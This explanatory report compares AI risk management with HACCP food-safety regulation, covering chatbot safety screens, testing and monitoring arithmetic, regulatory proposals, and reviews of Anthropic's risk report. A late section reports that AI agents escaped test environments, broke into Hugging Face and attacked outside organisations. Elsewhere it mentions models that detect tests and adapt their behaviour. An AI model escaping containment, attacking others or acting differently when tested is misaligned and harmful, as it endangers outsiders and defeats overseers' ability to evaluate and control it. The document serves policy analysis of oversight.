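| Release of a new version | An update weakens the model or a screen | No failure in 300 new test conversations | Full test before every release | Keep the old version, find the cause, test again |
| Message screen | The system does not recognise a user at risk | At most 8 misses in a day's 288 tests, and never all 3 in one check | 3 test conversations every 15 minutes | Use a fixed reply with crisis contacts; restore the last good version |
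| Answer screen | A harmful answer reaches the user | Same as above | Same as above | Withhold the model's answers on this subject; restore the last good version |

### What the screens achieve

Assume, pessimistically, that every at-risk conversation would end in a harmful answer if nothing stopped it. A screen that misses 1% of them achieves a 2-log reduction and leaves 10 harmful answers a day. If a second screen also misses 1%, and the two fail independently, the result is

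1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day

or one every ten days. But suppose that half of the conversations the first screen misses are ones the second can't recognise either, perhaps because both learned from the same examples. Then 5 a day get past both screens for that reason alone, and the second screen has merely halved the problem. Even if they shared only a tenth of their failures, about one harmful answer a day would remain, ten times the figure for independent screens.

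Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn against assuming that components fail independently. Drawing on their work on safety-critical systems such as flight controls, they expect a second, separately developed component to improve reliability, but consider it very difficult to establish by how much. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between failures. They review several techniques, including fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the smallest combinations of failures that could cause it. For this chatbot, a fault tree would show that a gap in the training data shared by both screens can defeat them at once.

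A user who tries ten phrasings of a request has nearly a 10% chance of getting past a screen that misses 1% of the requests it should block, if each attempt is independent. The real chance may be higher, because people learn from refusals.

The company could make the screens stricter, but false alarms are already common at these rates. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 other conversations, it produces 9,990 false alarms a day and 990 correct alarms. Checking every alarm for five minutes would take about 114 people working eight-hour days. Having a clinician approve every conversation, as in the counselling framework, would take more than 10,000 clinicians even at five minutes per conversation.

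### How many tests the company needs

The sampling formula for contaminated packets also applies to test conversations. The company needs about 300 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a screen misses fewer than 1% of at-risk conversations. It needs about 300,000 to show a miss rate below 0.001%, which would match the 5-log standard for juice. The chatbot takes 300 days to have that many at-risk conversations.

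A company can generate 300,000 test conversations by computer, but if they are variations on a few hundred originals, they provide much less evidence than 300,000 independent conversations would. The tests also have to resemble what people in distress write.

With a release limit of no failures in 300, a screen that misses exactly 1% would fail 95% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. To pass reliably, the company needs either a screen far better than its target or a larger test that permits a few failures.

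### Monitoring, corrective action and records

After release, the company can't simply count the dangerous conversations a screen misses, because it would have stopped any it knew about. But it can test the screen with conversations that it ought to flag, just as the juice plant sends test pieces through its metal detector.

The interval between checks determines how many people a breakdown can affect. If a screen stops working just after a check, about 10 at-risk conversations pass through it before the next check 15 minutes later. With the four-hour interval from Hubert's hot-food example, the number would be 167.

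A gradual decline is harder to spot than a breakdown. Three tests every 15 minutes make 288 a day. A screen that misses 1% of them would exceed the limit of 8 misses a day about once a year by chance. If its miss rate rose to 5%, it would exceed the limit on about 19 days out of 20, so the company would usually notice the decline within a day.

The chatbot differs most from juice in the corrective action for the product. A juice company can hold suspect bottles, but a user reads the chatbot's answer within seconds, and a recall can't undo that. The chatbot's company can review the conversations since the last good check and perhaps contact some of the users. Beyond that, it can only protect future users.

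*Deployment Corrections* (2023) groups the options after a model's release into limiting how often people can use it, restricting what it can do, and shutting it down. A restriction on one subject fits this hazard best. Shutdown would cut off people in the middle of a crisis, so the company should include that risk in the hazard analysis. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends testing in advance responses such as returning to an earlier version, and deciding which actions need human approval based on their consequences. The chatbot could switch to a fixed reply automatically, with a person deciding when to switch it back.

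The same publication proposes having the infrastructure that runs the system also generate the records. This takes little work and leaves few gaps. The log should contain the actual score the screen gave each conversation, the threshold and the software version, just as a juice company has to record the actual temperature. But if the screen wrongly scores a dangerous conversation as safe, the automatic record will repeat the mistake, so someone has to verify the scores by reading the conversations.

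Random sampling is a poor way to find missed conversations. With one screen, the 10 it missed are among about 989,000 that it did not flag, and reviewers would have to read about 256,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would do better to start with complaints and with conversations that scored just below the threshold. This review also raises a privacy problem that checking temperature charts does not, because reviewers would be reading some of the most private things people write.

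### Hazards missing from the plan

A HACCP plan controls only the hazards its team has thought of. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes identifying every hazard as a common difficulty and advises against relying on hazard analysis alone. Food companies can consult decades of illness data, but AI developers have a much shorter record to draw on, and their products change much faster.

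Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate how likely and severe accidents are, can help with the search for hazards. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) consider a complete list of AI hazards impossible. They instead have assessors work through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, how it can interact with the world, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessors take one characteristic at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible.

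Applying this exercise to the chatbot's memory might reveal a hazard that the plan above leaves out. A chatbot that remembers what someone has confided over months could become their main source of support and keep them from seeking help, without giving an answer that a screen would flag. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish between the harm a system causes by doing something well and the harm it causes by making mistakes, and they expect the first kind to be greater. The plan above deals almost entirely with mistakes.

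Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for hazards in the relations between people and machines. They first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives, and ask how each control action could become unsafe. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted the method to AI and tried it on a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. In the sepsis case, a baby could come to harm because a doctor misread the alert or trusted it too much, even if an audit of the model alone found its performance acceptable.

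The chatbot has similar weak points. Both screens could work perfectly and the system could still send the user the number of a crisis line that doesn't operate in their country. Or a product team, tired of complaints about false alarms, could raise the threshold without telling the people who validated it. HACCP might catch the second problem if the company treats raising the threshold as a change that requires revalidation. It would probably miss the first, because every control point would be within its limits. Koessler and Schuett had this sort of interaction in mind, and STPA is one of the ten techniques they selected.

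### No equivalent of pasteurisation

Food scientists know how heat kills bacteria, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody has a comparable understanding of how a large AI model works. Developers therefore have to test the model from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby think gives very low confidence in it. They also compare relying on adjustments to the model itself to having a fox guard the henhouse.

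They recommend a separate guard, a component that checks the main system's behaviour. Engineers should be able to establish the guard's reliability more firmly than the main system's. This works best where checking a result is easier than producing it. A guard could probably recognise explicit instructions for self-harm. But an ordinary remark may be dangerous only because of who reads it, and recognising that takes about as much understanding as writing a good answer. The guard then has to be another learned model, with the same weakness as the first. The screens in the example are worth having, but the company can't validate them the way a dairy validates a pasteuriser.

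Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that each field combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They argue that AI needs both, but that strong guarantees are hard to provide because current models are opaque.

Choosing critical limits is just as difficult. In a nuclear plant, engineers can set limits on a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, that they have linked to the state of the reactor. The chatbot's miss rate has no such established link to injuries. Touzet and colleagues likewise point out that scores on tests of what AI models can do are inputs to an estimate of risk and do not themselves measure harm.

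Probabilistic risk assessment makes this uncertainty visible. Wisakanto and colleagues propose using broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and recording the assumptions behind them. Suppose that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 of the harmful answers leads to a serious injury. Ten harmful answers a day would then cause between about one injury every three years and about 36 a year. The company can't tell from a 1% miss rate which of these injury rates it is accepting. The estimate doesn't resolve that either, but it shows that research on what happens to users after a bad answer could be more useful than measuring the miss rate more precisely.

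### Systems that change after release

Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and new uses can outpace an AI system's safeguards. HACCP calls for validating the plan again after each relevant change, which developers would have to do very often for a chatbot. If they released an update every week and tested each one on 300 new conversations, they would need 15,600 conversations a year. With 300,000 per release, they would need 15.6 million. Reusing old conversations takes less work, but developers may end up tuning the system to pass them.

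The conditions the chatbot works in also change, even when nobody updates it. If teenagers adopt a new slang term for self-harm, the screen may miss it but still pass every daily test until someone adds the term to the test conversations. Wisakanto and colleagues add that testers increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it, so even 300,000 clean results might be poor evidence of how the chatbot behaves in real use.

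STPA can help a company keep track of such changes, because analysts can redraw the control diagram when a tool, team or group of users changes. But the analysis takes time and expertise, and the results depend on who does it. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their findings. A company that updates its chatbot every week could hardly repeat the full analysis for each release, so it would need a rule for deciding which changes are large enough to require a new one.

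## Requiring AI developers to plan for and control hazards

The chatbot company in the previous section wrote its plan voluntarily. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that governments should require this kind of planning from AI companies, much as they do from food companies. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote the 2003 framework for management-based regulation. Colton Crum is a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame.

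A guardrail here means a fixed rule, such as a ban on a technology, a prescribed design or a required test score. A leash is a duty to keep watching and controlling an AI system throughout its development and use, while allowing the system some freedom.

### Why fixed rules often fit AI badly

The argument starts from conditions that AI shares with food and that favour HACCP. AI systems differ greatly and change quickly, and regulators often can't measure the effects they care about. Coglianese and Crum give three examples of harm: a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, social media feeds that recommended material about suicide to a 14-year-old girl who later took her own life, and an experimental Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. It is hard to think of one design standard or performance test that would have covered all three.

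Even a rule aimed at a single problem can fail to prevent it. If a government bans race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may stop developers from checking whether it does. Narrow tasks are easier to regulate. For instance, regulators can test AI-assisted car brakes the same way as any other brakes.

Under the proposal, a company would document what its system is for and how it could fail, test it (including by having people attack it), monitor it after release and revise the plan. Regulators could see the documents and the training information, and outsiders could audit them. In the Arizona case, the car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify what she was. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night-time testing. That is possible,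 but it is easier to say in hindsight, because a reviewer in 2017 would have had to pick out darkness from a long list of conditions that deserved more testing.

### Who is covered, and what they have to do

Coglianese and Crum would decide which AI systems to cover by first asking whether a person doing the system's task would face safety rules. If so, the system should presumably face management requirements. If not, the regulator can ask what the worst outcome would be. A streaming service might lose a customer because of a bad film recommendation, while a robotic pizza delivery car could run someone over. They also want regulators to compare an AI system's mistakes with those that people already make.

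This works well for driving or reading X-rays. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which has no single human counterpart and may do the most harm in a use its developer never planned. Coglianese and Crum recognise this and would set broader requirements for such models. For the most capable models, the EU and California take a cruder approach and rely largely on the amount of computation used in training, which can at least be measured before anyone knows how the model will be used.

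The required measures would vary with the possible harm and the company's record. A developer whose models have leaked sensitive information might have to monitor more often, publish more test results or get its plan approved. The regulator would also need to know the source of the problem. The company may want something harmful, or it may have good intentions but train the model towards the wrong objective, such as maximum watch time. The model may also act against its developer's instructions. Compulsory planning seems most useful for the company with good intentions, which would probably want to fix the objective once it noticed the mistake. It does much less to stop a company that wants the harmful result, because that company writes its own plan.

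Coglianese and Crum use the term "human oversight" to include audits, people working alongside AI, and human expertise built into training. A model that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays might learn to rely on the timestamp in the corner of the image. Developers can steer it towards the chest by adding data on where radiologists look. This is expensive and doesn't always work, so companies would only have to consider the method and explain their decision.

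The Arizona car also had a person responsible for taking over, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone. The car would have satisfied a rule that merely requires a human in charge, so the rule also needs to cover what that person must do and whether they can realistically do it in time.

Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing supervision, companies may just "go through the motions" when they produce analyses and plans. They therefore consider some kind of auditing necessary, but leave open who should do it and what developers should have to disclose. Those questions need answers, given that US reviewers found incomplete hazard analyses in 42 of 47 meat and poultry plants.

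### How far the food evidence supports the proposal

Coglianese and Crum cite Minor and Parrett's study of the juice HACCP rule as evidence that management-based regulation works. But juice is a favourable case because the industry is narrow and has a proven treatment and a numerical limit. A developer of a general-purpose model has none of these advantages. Raw poultry, where the government has kept missing its *Salmonella* targets, is a closer comparison.

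They also cite research showing that toxic air pollution fell in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it. This case is closer to AI in one respect, because the factories varied widely and the laws did not prescribe a particular treatment. But using fewer toxic chemicals often saves a factory money. Some AI safety measures will also save developers money, while others will delay a product or make it less useful.

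Coglianese and Crum reasonably answer the objection about juice by noting that governments can combine fixed rules with management duties. Where a risk is well understood, the law can prescribe the response. Their example is requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline information when someone asks for instructions for self-harm. The developer would still have to look for risks that no rule covers. The juice rule also combines the two, so the study supports the combination better than it supports planning duties alone.

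An inspector could also check the hotline rule easily, at least for explicit requests, by typing in a few hundred of them and reading the replies. The rule would do little for a user who never asks directly, and recognising that user was the hardest part of the chatbot plan. The fixed rule can set a minimum, but it leaves most of the work to the company.

### Letting governments set the acceptable risk

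*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which Özcan wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, usually by testing for conditions defined in advance, and government or third-party inspectors check them at the start and repeatedly afterwards. Özcan finds that AI developers instead mostly govern themselves, looking for loosely defined conditions to which they may respond with loosely defined measures.

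The two proposals overlap on inspection, since Coglianese and Crum also want audits. They differ more on who decides what is safe enough. If developers decide, each can call its existing level of risk acceptable, which is what Cliver complained about in food. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that sets a strict limit may lose customers to one that doesn't.

But a government can only enforce a limit that someone can measure. Food regulation is only a partial model here, because the USDA withdrew its proposed *Salmonella* limits for raw poultry. For AI, a limit such as "no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophe" would be clear in principle, but nobody can currently show that a model meets it. A government could more usefully start by setting the conditions that trigger action, such as which test results must stop a release. It would have to revise these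 conditions often, and some would prove wrong, but developers would no longer be choosing their own.

### The rules in late 2026

Current laws mix these approaches. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is the closest to HACCP. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and requires a "continuous iterative process" in which the developer identifies foreseeable risks, evaluates them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds risks that emerge after release, and takes measures against them. The developer must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which resemble critical limits. However, the developer chooses those thresholds, and the Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without giving a figure. A general-purpose chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 9 would probably not cover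 the example in the previous section.

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it must write a safety framework, define in advance which risks they would accept, assess each model and report to the Commission's AI Office. Their analysis must cover four hazards: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This requirement partly fixes the weakness of letting a company write its own list of hazards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed the code, but Meta refused.

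California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, though the developers choose most of its contents. The law also covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally, forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects certain employees who report dangers. US seafood workers who exposed false HACCP records had no such special protection.

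| Rule | Planning | Implementation | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Usually the developer itself before sale, an outside body for some products; national authorities afterwards | Due in August 2026 under the original Act; the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it, to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
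| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Yes, for signatories | AI Office; independent evaluators in many cases | Voluntary, but the Act's underlying duties are binding and enforceable |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, with publication | Yes, of the developer's own framework | State attorney general; no compulsory outside audit | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

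### Can outsiders judge the plans?

In HACCP terms, one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy sets a critical limit of twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at that rate and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

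In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

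METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

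The August wording was not necessarily false, but the public report gave readers something like a ticked box, whereas a juice processor has to record the actual temperature. The measurement was also very imprecise. METR estimated the pace in October at about 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A sensible plant with a thermometer that unreliable would act well before the reading reached the limit.

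According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on that estimate for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly 28 person-weeks for one risk at one company. If five developers each had four such risks to check, an annual round would take about 550 person-weeks, or 12 people working full time. A government could afford this, although it might struggle to hire the right 12 people. Even with this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as open to several interpretations.

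Access is the bigger problem. Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Publishing those details might increase the risk under review, but that is a reason to keep them from competitors, not from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A USDA inspector doesn't depend on a meat plant's goodwill for access, but Bot Mutiny reports METR's own acknowledgement that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

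An earlier review of another part of the August report had even weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Reading a report is also a poor way to find out whether the controls work. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The chatbot company in the previous section tested its screens every 15 minutes to avoid such gaps. A reviewer with only the plan would probably have seen a classifier listed and missed the gap. To find it, someone had to send test messages through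 the system.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it rather alarming. Regulators should want more disclosure of this kind, so they must be careful not to make the companies that disclose most look the most dangerous.

### Agents that escaped during testing

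The first major test of the EU rules concerns harm that occurred before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked both companies for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

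The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources and cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The line between research and production matters less in food, because a bad recipe in a test kitchen doesn't reach customers, whereas an AI agent can harm outsiders before its developer has sold anything. If the exemption applies, the law omits the step where the harm occurred, as a HACCP flow diagram would if it left out a pipe.

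There is still a case for the exemption. OpenAI's models escaped during cybersecurity evaluations, which a regulator should want developers to run. If every accident in a test led to a fine, developers might run fewer tests. The Commission could avoid this by penalizing companies only for careless containment, judged by whether they had assessed the chance of an escape, limited the agents' access and noticed quickly when the limits failed.

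### When a test could delay a release

The incentive model from 2003 shows why developers might avoid such tests even without accidents. Suppose a developer is considering an extra test that costs $1 million. It sees a 10% chance of finding a flaw that it can fix cheaply and that would otherwise cost it $50 million in lost customers. It also sees a 10% chance of finding a danger to the public that would take a month to fix, at a cost of $200 million in delayed revenue. If the developer is free to ignore the danger, the test is worth

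(0.1 × $50 million) − $1 million = $4 million

and the developer runs it. If the law forces it to delay the release whenever it finds the danger, the value becomes

(0.1 × $50 million) − (0.1 × $200 million) − $1 million = −$16 million

and it would prefer not to know. To change its mind, the expected penalty for skipping the test has to exceed $16 million. The expected penalty for finding the danger and releasing anyway has to exceed $200 million. All these figures are invented, and they leave out the damage to the developer's own reputation and any lawsuits if the danger became real, which would make it more willing to test.

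California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too low to deter the developer in this example, unless the state could prove many violations. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $900 million for a developer with $30 billion in turnover. If the Commission had a one-in-four chance of discovering that the developer had ignored the danger, the expected fine would be $225 million, just enough to deter it. If the chance were one in ten, the expected fine would be $90 million, and the developer would save money by releasing the model.

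Higher fines would not stop a developer from choosing a weak test. If the test found only one in five of the problems that a good one would find, the test's expected cost would fall from $16 million to $4 million, and the developer could truthfully report that it had tested for the hazard. A regulator would have to know enough about testing to object to a weak test. It could also specify the test itself or have an outside evaluator run it. The EU code partly does this with its compulsory hazards and independent evaluators, while California mostly lets developers choose their own tests.
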